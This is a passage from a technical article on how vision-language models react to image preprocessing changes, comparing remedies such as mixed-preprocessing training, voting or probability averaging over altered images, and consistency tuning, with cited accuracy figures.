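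In the ImageNet-S experiment, training on varied preprocessing raised a classifier's worst score by almost four points and lowered its score with the usual resize method by 0.4 points. The closest test for VLMs is in *Res-Bench*, where fine-tuning on mixed image sizes barely reduced the fluctuations. No published experiment seems to train a VLM on a mixture of decoders and resizing rules. Doing so would require access to the model's weights, a training run and a full set of new evaluations.

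The last remedy is to ask the question about several versions of the image and combine the answers. With a hosted model, this means taking a majority vote. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tried it with Claude 4.5 Haiku on a sample of MMMU questions, which require both images and text:

| Method | Requests per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 66.08% |
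| Vote over repeats of the same image | 6 | 67.09% |
| Vote over altered images | 6 | 67.59% |
| Vote over rewordings of the question | 2, plus 1 to reword | 68.09% |

These percentages fit a total of 398 questions, of which the four methods got 263, 267, 269 and 271 right. On those counts, altering the images gained two questions over repeating them unchanged and six over a single answer. The gain of six would be statistically significant only if fewer than ten questions had switched between right and wrong. Changing the image and the wording together scored 65.08%, worse than a single request.

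The experiment altered images only by rotating them up to 3° and changing their brightness and contrast by up to 5%, so it doesn't show whether voting over different resizes or JPEG settings would protect against a change in preprocessing. Kozodoi and colleagues also warn that voting can amplify confidently wrong answers.

A team that runs its own model can average the probabilities for each token instead of voting. Suppose the model reads a digit in three versions of a receipt and assigns probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10% that it is an 8 rather than a 3. A vote would choose 8 by two to one, but averaging would choose 3, because the model's greater confidence about the third version lowers the average probability of an 8 to 40%.

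In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) tested averaging on SmolVLM2-2.2B with nine benchmarks. Averaging over eight altered versions of both the image and the question raised the mean score from 43.8 to 47.9, but almost half of that gain came from two benchmarks on which the model had scored zero without averaging. Altering only the image lowered the mean slightly, to 43.5. Scores on three benchmarks that involve reading text in images rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points, while the score on AMBER, which uses yes-or-no questions, fell by 4.0. With 16 versions, each question took 3.3 times as long and peak memory use was 1.9 times as high.

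Combining answers can't fix a fault that affects every version. If the server ignores orientation flags, all six copies of a portrait photograph will be sideways. Combining answers is a reasonable last resort for fragile items, after the team has matched the reference pipeline as closely as it can.

A remedy can also make answers more consistent without making many more of them right. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's weights for each question until its answers to different versions of the question agreed. On images redrawn in artistic styles, Qwen2-VL's consistency score rose from 61.7 to 99.1, but its accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%. A team that measured only the answer-change rate would think the remedy had nearly solved the problem.
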